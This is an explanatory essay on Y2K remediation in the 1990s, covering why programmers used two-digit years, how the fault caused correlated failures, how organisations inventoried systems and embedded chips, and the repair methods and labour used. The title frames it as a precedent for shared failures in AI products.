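# Y2K remediation as a precedent for preventing correlated AI failure

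## The two-digit year and the effort to fix it before 2000

The Year 2000 (Y2K) problem was a fault in software that stored years as two digits. Such software stored 2000 as 00 and so could not tell it from 1900. During the 1990s, and especially in 1998 and 1999, governments and companies worldwide searched their computer systems for the fault, repaired or replaced what they found, and tested the results. This work was called remediation, and most estimates put its cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its deadline was the rollover from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000, which few serious failures followed.

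The organisers of Y2K remediation were trying to stop many unrelated systems from breaking at about the same time for the same reason. Artificial intelligence raises a similar worry, since many products can run on the same model. How far the comparison holds depends a good deal on what kind of fault the two-digit year was and how it became so widespread.

### Why programmers left out the century

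The habit of writing years with two digits is older than the computer. In Columbia Engineering's oral history of Y2K, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, traces it to punched cards. The most popular card, IBM's, had 80 columns, each holding roughly one character. People who had to fit a whole record onto a card looked for characters to drop, and the "19" at the start of the year was an easy choice. Many early computer databases were copies of the card images, so they kept the two-digit year. Bellovin thinks those machines could have handled records of 82 characters instead of 80, but nobody was planning that far ahead.

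Storage was also expensive. Bruno Lacaria, who ran computing services at the University of Pittsburgh, recalled in the university's *Year 2000* (1996) an estimate that storing one character cost 13 cents a day. At that price, two extra digits on each of 10,000 records would have cost $2,600 a day. Omitting them meant that the software would eventually fail, but developers assumed that their programs would last only five to seven years and be out of use by then. MIT Technology Review's *Why 2K?* (1999) gives the explanation as "We didn't think the old programs would last."

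Programmers could always have used four digits for the year. Bob Bemer, an early contributor to the business programming language COBOL, said so with some bitterness in a statement in the Computer History Museum's online archive. A COBOL programmer declares the size of each piece of data in a "picture clause", where PIC 99 reserves two digits for a year and PIC 9999 reserves four. Bemer held that the longer form would have prevented the whole problem. Some designers looked further ahead. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI notes in *Computer-Related Risks* (2000) that the 1965 design for the Multics operating system counted microseconds in a 71-bit clock, enough for about 75 million years.

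The two-digit year stayed in use after memory became cheap. The United States Senate set up a special committee on the problem in 1998, and its first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), attributes this to compatibility. New hardware and software had to exchange data with older versions, and a system with four-digit years needed extra work to exchange data with one that used two. Old equipment also stayed in use longer than planned because its owners kept updating it in layers. Peter de Jager, the Canadian consultant who became the best-known voice on the subject, said in the Columbia Engineering interviews that a bank might have more than 50,000 programs, with the output of one serving as the input of another. Whoever lengthened the year in one program therefore had to change the programs connected to it, and eventually the supplier's software as well. By the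 1990s the original reason for the short year had largely gone, but each new program built to match the old ones made it harder to abandon. In *Year 2000 Problem* (1999), Richard Nunno of the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, reported two-digit years even in recently designed systems and attributed them to habit as well as compatibility.

### What the missing digits did to a calculation

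Suppose a program calculates ages by subtracting the two-digit year of birth from the two-digit current year. For a person born in 1960, it correctly computes 99 - 60 = 39 in 1999, but in 2000 it computes 00 - 60 = -60 instead of 40. The result is off by exactly 100 years because the programmer left out the century. The same error affects any interval that crosses into 2000, but intervals wholly within the 1900s come out correctly, which is why the method worked for decades.

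Comparisons fail for the same reason. Since 00 is less than 99, a program that sorts by date puts records from 2000 before records from 1999, and a credit card that expires in 00 appears to have expired long ago.

The effect a user saw depended on how the rest of the program handled the bad number. The Senate committee described three possibilities: the computer might stop altogether, print an obviously wrong result such as an age of -60, or produce invalid data that nobody noticed until much later. The third can happen easily because a field meant for ages may have no room for a minus sign. If the program drops the sign, a 40-year-old's age is recorded as 60. That record looks like any other, and a pension or insurance program could act on it. In one of the committee's examples, the seven years from July 1998 to July 2005 come out as 93, which is 05 - 98 without its minus sign.

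Two-digit years caused errors well before 2000, because they are ambiguous for people about 100 or older. Neumann collected several cases. In 1992, Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, received an invitation to kindergarten along with other people born in '88. That mistake was harmless and obvious. In another case, a medical program took a birth year entered as 89 to be 1989 and passed the white-blood-cell count of a man nearly 100 years old as normal, which gave the person reading the result no reason to check it.

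Silent errors could also spread, because a machine that kept running with wrong dates kept sending them to other machines, while a crashed machine sent nothing. Nunno warned in *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1999) that false information from an unrepaired system could corrupt the database of a repaired one, and that flawed data could enter government computers from private companies or from abroad. An organisation could therefore repair all its own systems properly and still end up with bad records.

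### Failures on other dates

Software that worked with future dates had to handle the year 2000 well before midnight on 31 December 1999. A program that looked 25 years ahead first had to handle a 00 in 1975, and Neumann passes on a reader's memory of an article from that year about 25-year projection programs that had begun to fail. Five-year planning programs had to handle 2000 from 1995, and credit cards, which ran on a cycle of about four years, followed in 1996. By December 1996 the University of Pittsburgh had students who would graduate in 2000, and its student systems were among the first it dealt with.

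Food with a long shelf life had the same effect. Martyn Thomas, who led Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, told Columbia Engineering that a British grocer, which he remembered as Marks & Spencer, received tinned meat in the late 1980s with a use-by date of 01/00. The warehouse software read this as January 1900 and rejected the tins as more than 80 years old. The shop ordered replacements, and the software rejected those too.

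A system that came through 1 January 2000 safely might still fail on 29 February, or on 31 December, the 366th day of the year. Years divisible by four are leap years, except for century years not divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Software that read 00 as 1900 would go straight from 28 February to 1 March. A programmer who knew only the four-year rule would get 2000 right by luck, but one who also knew the exception for century years, and not the rule for years divisible by 400, could make the same mistake even in software with four-digit years.

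A failure of the last sort had already happened. Neumann records that at midnight on New Year's Eve 1996, all the computers at the Tiwai Point aluminium smelter in New Zealand shut down because their program did not allow for a 366th day. Five smelting cells overheated beyond repair, at a cost of more than NZ$1 million. The same failure occurred two hours later, at midnight local time, at the Bell Bay smelter in Tasmania. Both smelters used the same program, written by staff at Comalco.

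### Why separate systems were exposed together

The two smelters are a small example of correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause. The usual protection against a breakdown is a spare, which helps only if it still works when the original fails. Suppose two machines each fail on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will fail on the same day about once in a million days, so the second is a very good backup for the first. But if both contain the same date fault, the second can't replace the first when the date triggers it.

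Unlike the smelters, most of the systems exposed to the Y2K problem did not share a program. A payroll program at one company and a billing program at another might have different authors, languages and hardware, and an engineer comparing their code would have called them independent. But their authors had followed the same convention of writing the year with two digits, so the programs had the same flaw. They also had the same trigger, the change of date to 2000, which reached them at times that differed only by time zone.

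Links between systems added to the danger. Joseph Connor, the United Nations under-secretary-general for management, told a meeting in New York in December 1998 that Y2K could cause multiple simultaneous failures worldwide, and that bad data could set off a "domino effect" reaching even systems that were ready (United Nations, *In progress at UNHQ*, 1998). He gave the example of large airlines, many of which had said that their aircraft and operations would be ready but relied on hundreds of airport and air traffic control systems that they did not run. Connor also thought that past experience was little help in predicting what would break, although the timing was certain.

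Two things limited how many computers could fail together at midnight on January 1, 2000. A great many chips never use the date. The New York Review of Books explained that the computers in a car usually count miles, or the days or hours the car has run, and generally have no record of the year. The early failures also spread the trouble over time. A business whose card reader rejected an expiry date of 00 in 1998 could fix the fault on an ordinary working day, when suppliers and technicians were free to help, and it had learned that the problem was real.

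### From de Jager's warning to the end of the programs

People knew about the fault long before anyone seriously tried to fix it. Bemer published a warning in 1979. De Jager noticed the two-digit year in the late 1970s, when he was a new computer operator at IBM, and told his manager, who said somebody would fix it in time. He told Columbia Engineering that he became nervous only after 1 January 1990, when an IBM office system that stored the year as a single digit went wrong. He then set the clock on his own computer to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched the machine off and waited ten minutes. When he turned it on again, it showed the year as 1984.

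De Jager's article "Doomsday 2000" appeared in the trade paper *Computerworld* in September 1993. In a passage reproduced by RVS, a German computing group, he compared his profession to a driver who sees the crash coming and can no longer avoid it. He wrote that the standard date format was faulty and would cost billions of dollars in programming effort. The problem, he added, was both the dates themselves and the reluctance of computer people to address them. De Jager later told IT World Canada that the headline was not his and that the article was a rather boring description of something to be fixed. The passage is livelier than that and uses the words "disaster" and "catastrophe", but in it he predicts expense and a loss of credibility for the industry, not the collapse of public services.

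The problem drew general attention from about 1995, according to Time's *The History And The Hype*, which suggests that the nearness of the date and the darker tone of the warnings both contributed. Nunno dates the first congressional hearing to 16 April 1996, when a House subcommittee examined the readiness of federal agencies. A hearing in May covered technical solutions, and one in September showed that many US states did not grasp the size of the problem. That year, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan also commissioned a study of the possible effects and urged President Clinton to put one of his aides in charge of the federal work.

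In February 1998, less than two years before the deadline, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion under John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office. The Senate voted on 2 April to create a special committee on the problem, and in July Clinton and Vice President Gore addressed the nation about it. By the end of the year, Congress had passed a law to encourage companies to share what they knew and had approved emergency money for repairs to federal systems.

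The wider international effort took shape on 11 December 1998, when official Y2K representatives of more than 120 countries met at the United Nations. Connor reminded them that 386 days remained, only about 260 of them working days. De Jager, who watched from the observers' gallery, told CIO's *International Intrigue* that he thought the worst of the dangers had passed. The meeting led to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (IY2KCC), a small body that linked national coordinators from February 1999.

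In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee noted hundreds of computer problems from the rollover, most of them quickly corrected and none seriously disruptive. People still dispute whether remediation prevented something much worse or the warnings were exaggerated.

The organisations then closed within weeks of one another. The Senate committee disbanded on the leap day, 29 February 2000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) had planned to close on 1 March, after informally monitoring the leap dates. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported that the President's Council stayed open until the end of March in case the extra day caused trouble.

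## Finding date-dependent code and equipment

To find its date faults, an organisation first had to know what systems it had. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, set out a standard sequence of five phases for a Y2K program in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997). During awareness, managers learn about the problem and put someone in charge. During assessment, staff list the organisation's systems and decide which to deal with first. They then repair, replace or retire those systems (renovation), test them (validation) and put them back into daily use (implementation).

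In 2000, GAO judged that agencies had universally adopted the guidance it and other federal bodies had issued, and that the common terms made progress easier to check. GAO was partly evaluating its own guidance, but the Pentagon did follow much the same five phases.

Agencies had little time for assessment, because GAO wanted repairs finished by mid-1998 to leave time for testing, which might take more than a year. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 departments and major agencies reported completing assessment, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost. The research company Gartner advised devoting no more than about a quarter of the total effort to awareness and assessment. Gene Dodaro (1998) reported in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, GAO's testimony to two House subcommittees, that the Air Force had used more than 45% of its available time on them.

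### From a list of systems to an order of repair

Assessment began with an inventory. GAO wanted agencies to record each system's owner, hardware and programming language, the work it supported, the other systems it exchanged data with, and whether adequate source code still existed. People write and edit a program as source code, and the computer runs a translated version that people can barely read. The inventory also had to cover equipment outside the computer department, such as telephone switches and building controls.

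The next step was triage, since an agency might not have the time, staff or money to repair everything. GAO divided systems into those an agency must convert or replace, those it should, and marginal ones that could wait. Systems in the first group were "mission-critical", meaning the agency could not do its main work without them. Staff were to rank systems by how much harm a failure would do and when it was likely to happen, which for some programs was well before 2000.

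In Dataquest's *Embedded '00's*, Peter de Jager suggested a rougher version for equipment, which he called "pure logic and hardly a methodology". An owner could list everything under electronic control, identify the items whose failure would matter, and work out how best to restore them.

Staff also had to trace the data that each system sent and received. A veteran's benefit payment, for example, depended on the Department of Veterans Affairs passing data to the Treasury, which passed it to the banks. GAO told agencies to map such links, notify every outside partner, and decide what to do if a partner's data arrived with bad dates or did not arrive. Where two systems used different date formats, programmers could write a small program, called a "bridge", to convert one format to the other.

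A military exercise in 1997 showed why the links between systems needed as much attention as the systems themselves. The organisers set the clocks forward past 1999, and one component of the Global Command and Control System, which commanders use to follow a battlefield, stopped working properly. It then sent error messages to the main computer, which shut down even though it had no Y2K fault.

By the end of assessment, an agency was supposed to have a definition of Y2K compliance, a ranked inventory, a repair schedule, test plans, and the beginnings of contingency plans for its critical systems. It also needed to know which systems it could not repair.

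### What a code scan could miss

Once programmers knew which systems mattered, they searched the source code for dates, often with commercial scanning tools. The simplest method was to search for names such as DATE, YEAR or YY. A scanner could then trace where the program copied the values stored under those names. But a search for DATE also matched every UPDATE, and it missed a date stored in a field called WORK-3. A year could also be part of a longer item, such as the first two digits of an account number, and have no name of its own.

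Some numbers that caused trouble were not really dates. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that programmers often gave the last record in a file the year 99 so it would sort to the end. A program that treated 99 as the end of the file could go wrong in 1999, when real records began to have the same value. Other programs had 19 written into them as a constant.

No single tool could find all the date-dependent code and equipment. The Senate committee reported that more than 500 programming languages were in use, and cited an estimate of 36 million programs to search.

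Scanning also depended on the owner still having the right source code. Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from a large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild the company's key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had typically made corrections in their own copies, left no documentation, and then changed jobs. A scan of the official copy would check a different program from the one in use. Even the original author might not have helped much. Thomas quotes Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, who reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he would have great difficulty following programs he had written 30 years before.

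If a system's source code was lost, GAO told agencies to mark the system as non-repairable, which usually meant replacing or retiring it. Most vendors kept their source code secret, so buyers could not inspect the code, but they could test the product, study the warranty and write to the vendor for an assurance.

### The Pentagon's incomplete inventory

Most organisations did not have a complete inventory of their systems before Y2K, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. The US Department of Defense, which had about 28,000 systems and more than 1.5 million computers, also lacked one. GAO's auditors documented the department's difficulties in detail.

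The Department of Defense meant to use a central database to manage its Y2K repairs. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1997) found duplicate, outdated and erroneous entries in it, and some that might consist of little more than a system's name. Of 223 systems in a modernisation program, 55% were listed with no connections to other systems and 26% with no responsible organisation. The Air Force found more than 1,100 systems in the database that were missing from its own list. The Army and Air Force trusted their own lists, but the Navy had no list and planned to rely on the central database.

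The Defense Department had not settled what counted as a "system". *Defense Computers* (GAO, 1998) reports that the F-16 fighter program counted 86 systems aboard the aircraft, while the program for the C-17 transport counted everything aboard as one. A separate GAO audit found that the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages military supplies, left thousands of software programs written by its field offices out of its inventory. Because the counting rules differed so much, the department's total of 28,000 systems was a poor guide to the amount of work ahead. The total also kept changing, as the count of systems that were not mission-critical rose by more than 3,700 between November 1997 and February 1998.

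Some of this confusion came from the nature of software. A National Academies Press case study of the Air Force compares software with a roof that a base commander was struggling to get repaired. Several groups disputed who was responsible for the roof, but everyone could see it. With a computer system, people often could not tell where it was, where it began and ended, or who was using it.

The unreliable inventory also made triage unreliable. Each branch of the department chose its own priorities, so one branch's videoconferencing system could have the same mission-critical label as another's logistics system. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, estimated that a common ranking would cut the number of top-priority systems, officially 2,915, by a factor of ten or more. Repairs to less important systems were progressing almost as fast as repairs to the critical ones.

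In February 1998 the department classified the database as secret because detailed information on all its critical systems had been available on the internet. The precaution was sensible, but it left system managers unable to update their entries or look up the systems connected to theirs. These reports may give too negative a picture, since auditors look for faults and the program was still under way, but defence officials agreed with GAO about the state of the database.

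### How many chips would fail

The Pentagon knew even less about its equipment. It did not know the compliance status of 59,000 out of about 100,000 items such as lifts, security systems and medical devices. Many such machines contain an embedded system, a processor with its own software built into the equipment.

Engineers could not examine chips embedded in equipment as they would a payroll program, because the chips were hard to reach and their software often had no documentation. The Senate committee explained that a single circuit board might hold 20 to 50 chips from various manufacturers, and that a vendor might use different chips in two devices with the same name, model number and year. Even if one pump passed its test, an apparently identical pump could still fail.

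Forecasters tried to estimate the number of failures. According to NZ Herald, Gartner thought that 50 billion embedded devices were in daily use and that the simplest would rarely fail. Tech Monitor reported forecasts of much higher failure rates for large control systems. The forecasts' percentages count different things, so they don't contradict each other.

| Reported by | What the figure counts | Share |
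|---|---|---|
| Thomas, from a UK government report | Embedded systems failing compliance tests, 1997 | About 5% |
| Thomas, from the same report | More sophisticated embedded systems | 50–80% |
| Thomas, from the same report | Overall rate in manufacturing | About 15% |
| The New York Review of Books | Devices and systems whose calendar functions might cause errors | 1–2% |
| Tech Monitor | Large embedded systems showing anomalies through 2001 | At least 35% |
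| Tech Monitor | Processors with indirect contact with a clock | Under 0.25% |
| NZ Herald, from Gartner | Microcontrollers, the simplest processors | Under 0.001% |
| Senate committee, projection from late 1998 and early 1999 | Chips | 2–3% |
| Senate committee, estimate from late 1999 | Chips | 0.001% |

A large control system may contain 1,000 chips. If one of them has a date fault, only 0.1% of the chips are faulty, but the whole system counts as faulty. A high failure rate for systems can therefore be consistent with a very low one for chips.

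The totals in billions are just as hard to interpret. The UK report gave 7 billion as the number of embedded systems distributed worldwide in 1996. McCormick's *The Hidden Threat of Embedded Systems* gives the same number for microprocessors and microcontrollers shipped that year, so the UK figure probably counts one year's chips. Multiplying 7 billion by the 5% failure rate gives 350 million faulty devices, but that result is meaningless if the 7 billion are chips and the 5% refers to whole pieces of equipment.

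Both Senate figures count chips, so they can be compared directly, and the later estimate is 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. At a rate of 2%, its engineers would have had about 800 faulty ones to find. At 0.001%, the expected number would be 0.4, and quite possibly there would be none. In practice the faults would come in batches, since identical chips with identical software have identical faults.

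The committee took the lower figure from an analysis of tests in the last three months of 1999. By then owners had repaired or replaced a lot of equipment, which may have lowered the rate. The figure also equals Gartner's upper limit for microcontrollers, the processors in door chimes and refrigerators. That may be a coincidence, but most chips are in such simple devices, so an average over all chips would be a poor guide to the controls of a chemical plant.

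### Clocks without calendars

The rate is low partly because many processors, like those in cars, measure elapsed time without keeping the date. A processor's clock uses a crystal that vibrates at a steady rate, and a program can measure ten seconds by counting the pulses. The first IBM personal computers had such a timer but lost the date whenever someone switched them off. IBM later added a second clock, with a battery, to keep the date. A machine that only has to hold a valve open for ten seconds doesn't need the second clock.

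A device could fail at the rollover only if it kept a calendar date, used the year in some operation, and handled 00 wrongly. The food company Kraft checked 832 programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run factory machinery. About 10% of them, or 83, used dates, and 4% of those had a date problem. That is about three controllers, or 0.4% of the total.

It was not always obvious from a machine's function that it used dates. Jeanne Sheldon, a Microsoft testing expert, gave The New York Review of Books the example of an assembly line that measures its speed by dividing the number of items made by the time elapsed. This does not require knowing the year, but if the controller calculates the elapsed time from two calendar dates, the result turns negative at the rollover and the line stops. Restarting the controller would fix the problem, because both dates would then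 fall in 2000.

"Failure" in these surveys could also mean a much milder problem than a stopped machine. The standard that the British Standards Institution published in January 1997 required every stored date to make its century clear, so a controller that ran its pump perfectly but stamped each reading with the year 1900 would not comply. Many industrial controllers used dates mainly to stamp readings that another computer collected to show trends, and lifts kept dates for maintenance and alarms.

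Owners could not always tell a fault that only produced bad records from a dangerous one. Process Engineering's *Leap Year of Faith* (2000) cites a survey by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in which the source of the problem could not be found in 53% of the non-compliant systems. Bad records could also halt production and waste food. Kraft classed all its controllers as mission-critical because it had to stop any process it could not monitor, and destroy any food it could not confirm was properly cooked.

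Thomas lists several faults that went beyond record-keeping. Britain's Ministry of Defence found one in the field equipment that activates the Rapier anti-aircraft missile. The fault would have prevented the missile from firing. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled steering control on ships and caused fire detection systems to fail. BP Exploration corrected an error on its oil platforms and told its consultants that finding it had justified the company's whole Y2K program.

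Thomas also quotes a 1999 IY2KCC warning that controllers with a date fault tended to fail completely, and that their backups would fail too because they had a similar design.

These cases cannot show how common such faults were, because Thomas, a former Y2K consultant, chose memorable examples and mostly didn't say how many devices the owners had checked to find them. But Thomas also acknowledges the trade's excesses, recalling suppliers who refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements.

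The IY2KCC concluded that equipment had posed serious risks in only a small number of situations, but when the work began, nobody knew which power plants, telephone systems, lifts or chemical plants contained them. The organisations that depended most on technology had to start early and test widely. Those that started later could use the earlier results to focus on the equipment known to cause trouble.

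## Repairing the code: methods, programmers and cost

A programmer who found a two-digit year could change the stored data, change the program that used it, or get rid of both. The Senate committee's 1999 report reprinted ten approaches from *BYTE* magazine, ranging from rewriting every date to going back to manual work. *The Year 2000 FAQ* (Sandler, 1998) collected messages that programmers sent to a mailing list while choosing among these methods. Some of the programmers sold Y2K services, but they disagreed openly about what each repair would cost and how it might go wrong.

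### Lengthening the year

Field expansion means storing four-digit years everywhere. In COBOL, the programmer changes the declaration of the year from PIC 99 to PIC 9999, and a conversion program adds the century to the year in every stored record. The repaired software needs no rule for guessing the century and will work until the end of 9999.

Expanding years to four digits is difficult because it makes the records longer. Suppose a record begins with the date 991231, followed by an amount of money. After expansion, it begins with 19991231. A program still written for six-character dates reads 199912 as the 12th day of month 99 in the year 19, then starts reading the amount two characters too early. All the programs that use the file therefore have to change at the same time, including those that don't use the date.

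This was a daunting job for a large system. Gene Lynd of the Defense Logistics Agency described one application with nearly 4,000 files and about 2,100 programs. The agency ran six separate copies of it. Lynd wrote that changing one file at a time would take until the year 3000. Changing many at once would affect the whole system and the outside organisations that exchanged data with it. If the new version then failed, staff could not go back to the old programs, because those programs could no longer read the changed files.

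Bridge programs between repaired and unrepaired systems let owners spread the work out. They were meant to be temporary, but Francis Hensler, another contributor to the list, recalled that "temporary" conversion programs from an unrelated project 25 years earlier were still running every night.

Miro Medek of the consultancy Mitretek wrote in January 1997 that many companies preferred expansion although it was the slowest and most expensive method. Owners also had to redesign screens and printed reports that had no room for two more digits, and to pay for extra storage. Andrew Eldridge, who favoured changing programs instead of data, knew of an expansion project that had cost twice Gartner's guideline of $1 per line of code.

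### Assigning the century by rule

Date windowing keeps the two-digit year and uses a rule to assign it to a century. The rule switches from 20xx to 19xx at a two-digit value called the pivot year. With a pivot of 30, it looks like this:

```
if yy < 30:
    year = 2000 + yy
else:
    year = 1900 + yy
```

The program now reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, so it can handle any date from 1930 to 2029. For a person born in 1960, it now calculates an age in 2000 of 2000 - 1960 = 40, instead of the -60 it gave before the repair. Since the records keep their old length, programmers can repair programs and return them to use one at a time.

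Medek rated windowing cheaper and quicker than expansion, but it required closer reading of the code. A programmer had to find each place where the software compared or subtracted dates, apply the rule there, and test the new logic. One window might not suit every date in a program. In a contract's expiry date, 35 almost certainly means 2035, while in a pensioner's date of birth it means 1935.

Two systems that have each passed their own tests can also read the same date differently. If one uses a pivot of 30 and the other a pivot of 50, the first reads "35" as 1935 and the second as 2035. They differ on only 20 of the 100 possible values, those from 30 to 49, so they could exchange data for a long time before anyone noticed. But in 2000 those values included the birth years of most people in their fifties and sixties and the final year of a new 30-year mortgage. The Senate committee listed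 mismatched pivots among the problems that might appear after the rollover.

The window in the example is fixed, so from 1 January 2030 the program will read the current year as 1930. A program that processes future dates will fail sooner. Some systems with an earlier pivot failed this way in 2020.

A sliding window avoids the expiry date by moving with the calendar. Sandler gives the example of a window that starts 20 years before the current year, so it covers 1977 to 2076 in 1997 and 1981 to 2080 in 2001. But stored records keep the same two digits, so a program using this window would read a 1978 record, stored as 78, correctly in 1997 but as 2078 in 2001. A sliding window is safe only if the owner deletes or archives records before the window moves past them. The Defense Logistics Agency left a wide margin for old records by using a window that covered the current year, the 74 years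 before it and the 25 years after it.

No window can cover more than 100 years without extra information, but Lynd pointed out that such information sometimes exists. For example, a personnel program in 1995 can treat an employee with a birth year of 90 as 105 years old, because the agency does not employ five-year-olds.

Many files kept their records in order of a key that included the year. Windowing did not change the stored keys, so records from 2000 still came before records from 1999. IBM added a windowing option to its sorting software but did not plan to add one to indexed files. Brian Christenson, who worked on university systems, wondered whether some clients could accept lists in the wrong order, which would save a great deal of work.

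The programmers on the list disagreed about whether windowing was a proper repair. Eldridge argued that most two-digit years were never ambiguous, because a hiring date of 95 could only mean 1995. Eldridge blamed the code that compared the dates, and thought that requiring four digits everywhere committed organisations to an expensive and perhaps unsuitable solution. Peter de Jager wanted four digits everywhere because a manager could explain that standard to a new programmer in one sentence. De Jager expected a mixture of rules to cause "soft" errors, in which a calculation runs normally but gives a subtly wrong answer.

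Eldridge's case is persuasive for a single program whose dates have an obvious meaning, but de Jager's is stronger for a large organisation, where the next person to work on the code may not know which rule applies. In practice, organisations often chose according to how much time they had left. Medek predicted in early 1997 that companies would switch from expansion to windowing as time ran short. Dorobek (1999) reported in *Windowing could make Y2K linger* that the US government organisations using windowing were mostly those that could not rework their code or had no time to.

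Some officials told Dorobek that they would replace the windowed systems before the windows ran out. Don Arnold of the contractor Wang Federal Systems answered that people had said the same about two-digit years. Others were less worried, because agencies now had inventories and could track their repairs. The Department of Agriculture's database recorded whether each system had a windowed repair and the period the window covered. That was an improvement on the 1960s, when nobody kept a list of programs that would fail in 2000, but it would help only if someone kept the database up to date for decades.

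### Packing the year into the old space

Programmers could also store a four-digit year in the space the two-digit year had occupied. Two characters take up 16 bits, which can represent only 100 years as two decimal digits but 65,536 as a single binary number. The records stayed the same length, so programs that didn't use the date could keep working unchanged.

The owner has to convert the stored data and update every program that uses the date so that it can read the new code. The two characters are nonsense to an unrepaired program that reads them as digits, and to a person inspecting the file. One contributor to Sandler's collection warned against ingenious repairs in general, because the commercial tools that a company might need later often couldn't handle them.

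### Running the software in the past

The cheapest method in Medek's ranking, where it was possible, was to keep the program's dates in the twentieth century by setting its clock back 28 years, subtracting 28 from every year entered, and adding 28 to every year in the output. In 2000, the program's clock is set to 1972. The program records a person born in 1960 as born in 1932 and correctly calculates their age as 72 - 32 = 40.

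Shifting a date by 28 years keeps weekdays and leap years aligned. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day, so each date moves forward one weekday a year, and a leap year adds another day. Over 28 years, seven of them leap years, the shift is 28 + 7 = 35 days, or exactly five weeks. Since 28 is also a multiple of four, leap years line up with leap years. For example, 1 January 1972 and 1 January 2000 were both Saturdays, and both years had a 29 February. The pattern holds from 1901 to 2099 because every fourth year in that period is a leap year.

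Don Estes of 2000 Technologies described two ways to do this. Programmers could add the subtraction and addition to the program's own input and output routines, or put a filter outside the program without changing its code. The filter might work even when the source code was missing, although someone still had to work out which of the incoming numbers were dates. A company held a US patent on the second technique.

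The shifted program can handle only the years from 1928 to 2027. A birth year of 1927 becomes 1899, stored as 99, so in 2000 the program calculates an age of 72 - 99 = -27 instead of 73. The method also fails if a program contains rules for particular years, such as a special procedure for 96, and it can badly confuse a later programmer who does not know about it.

An even cruder method was to turn back the clock without adjusting the data. The Senate committee said that most repairs outside the United States were temporary clock rollbacks, which let owners claim compliance for the time being. That is a strong claim, given that the committee also admitted how little anyone knew about other countries' systems. But rollbacks would help to explain how some late starters finished so quickly.

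The committee's earlier list includes another stopgap, which it calls year interception. The program still miscalculates, and added code corrects the result, for example by adding 100 whenever an age comes out negative. This turns -60 into 40, but it does not work for comparisons or sorted lists, which produce no negative number to correct.

### Replacing the system

An owner could replace the old code by buying or writing a new system. Replacing a program cost the most when it did a lot of specialised work, but the new system could bring improvements that repairing the dates would not. According to the Senate committee, the US Postal Service completely renovated its information systems.

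The main risk of replacing a system was that the new one would be late. A company that ran out of time while windowing could still use the programs it had already repaired, but it couldn't use a half-finished accounting system. GAO warned in 1997 that some agencies' replacements might not be ready for testing until late 1999, which would leave almost no time to correct mistakes. It also told agencies that they might have to postpone other new systems to free money and staff for Y2K.

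Some new software also had the fault. In *Reflection on Y2K*, Young (2000), who managed two Y2K projects, mentions a system written in 1999 that used two-digit years and needed hasty repairs before the end of the year.

Most large organisations combined several of these methods. Carleton University in Canada, for example, installed suppliers' updated software on thousands of ordinary machines. IT Brew reports that staff started work 18 months ahead on the mainframe that held the university's grades and accounts, searching its code for years they could lengthen to four digits.

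### Finding enough programmers

Much of this work required people who could read COBOL, which many younger programmers had never learned. Dan Lohrmann, who ran computing for the state of Michigan, told IT Brew that upgrading COBOL code was "probably 90%" of the state's problem. Starting in 1997, a team of 200 worked on that code and on the state's other systems.

Raghavendra Rao of Satyam Computer Services made an early estimate of the programmer shortage in a message included in Sandler's collection. Rao estimated that the world's IBM mainframes held 180 billion lines of COBOL, maintained by about 900,000 programmers, and that repairing it all between 1996 and 1998 without neglecting other work would take at least 200,000 more. Satyam was an Indian company that exported programming services, so Rao had an interest in a high estimate. Rao also assumed that the work would not get much faster.

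Most of the extra labour came from existing staff. Young describes a "draft" in which people were doing their normal jobs one day and Y2K work the next, often unwillingly, because working on old COBOL systems didn't help a career in web software. Retired programmers came back for a last chance to earn some money. Contract programmers were paid for their overtime, while salaried employees often put their private lives on hold. De Jager had predicted in 1995 that salaries would go "through the roof" and that companies would poach each other's staff. These accounts suggest that pay rose for people with the right skills, but they are impressions, not wage statistics.

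Federal agencies had trouble competing for programmers. Government Executive's *Y2K poses personnel challenges for agencies* (1998) reported a GAO study that found high demand for programmers was making federal repairs harder and warned that the competition might get worse. Route Fifty's *Agencies suffer an IT worker drought, GAO says* (1998) described one case from the study, in which the Patent and Trademark Office lost three months because its contractor could not hire qualified people. The office eventually had to find another contractor.

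The government let agencies rehire federal retirees for Y2K work without reducing their salaries or military annuities, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. John Koskinen of the President's Council thought the federal government was fairly well staffed. The staff shortage caused delays, but there is little sign in these reports that it stopped whole programs.

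Organizations that outsourced the repairs still needed in-house experts. Young found that outsourcing worked well only when the customer could supply complete and accurate documentation, which many could not. Those customers had to take their most knowledgeable people off other projects to explain the software to the contractor.

### India's share of the work

Indian software companies were already growing fast when Y2K work arrived. India's software exports rose from $734 million in the financial year 1995–96 to about $4 billion in 1999–2000, according to NASSCOM, the industry's trade association. Tech Monitor reported an estimate that about 150 Indian companies had won Y2K contracts directly from foreign customers, with hundreds more working as subcontractors. The contracts would be worth about $2.5 billion in total, according to the same estimate.

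For 1998–99, NASSCOM put Y2K revenue at $560 million, which was 21.1% of software exports according to Tech Monitor, or a rounded 20% in the Indian news site Rediff. Some other figures are higher. A NASSCOM table published by the business site domain-b shows $1.1 billion of Y2K business in 1999, out of exports of $3.8 billion. The table's forecast of $5.9 billion in exports for 2000 was well above the $4 billion that NASSCOM counted for 1999–2000, so its 1999 figures are probably too high as well.

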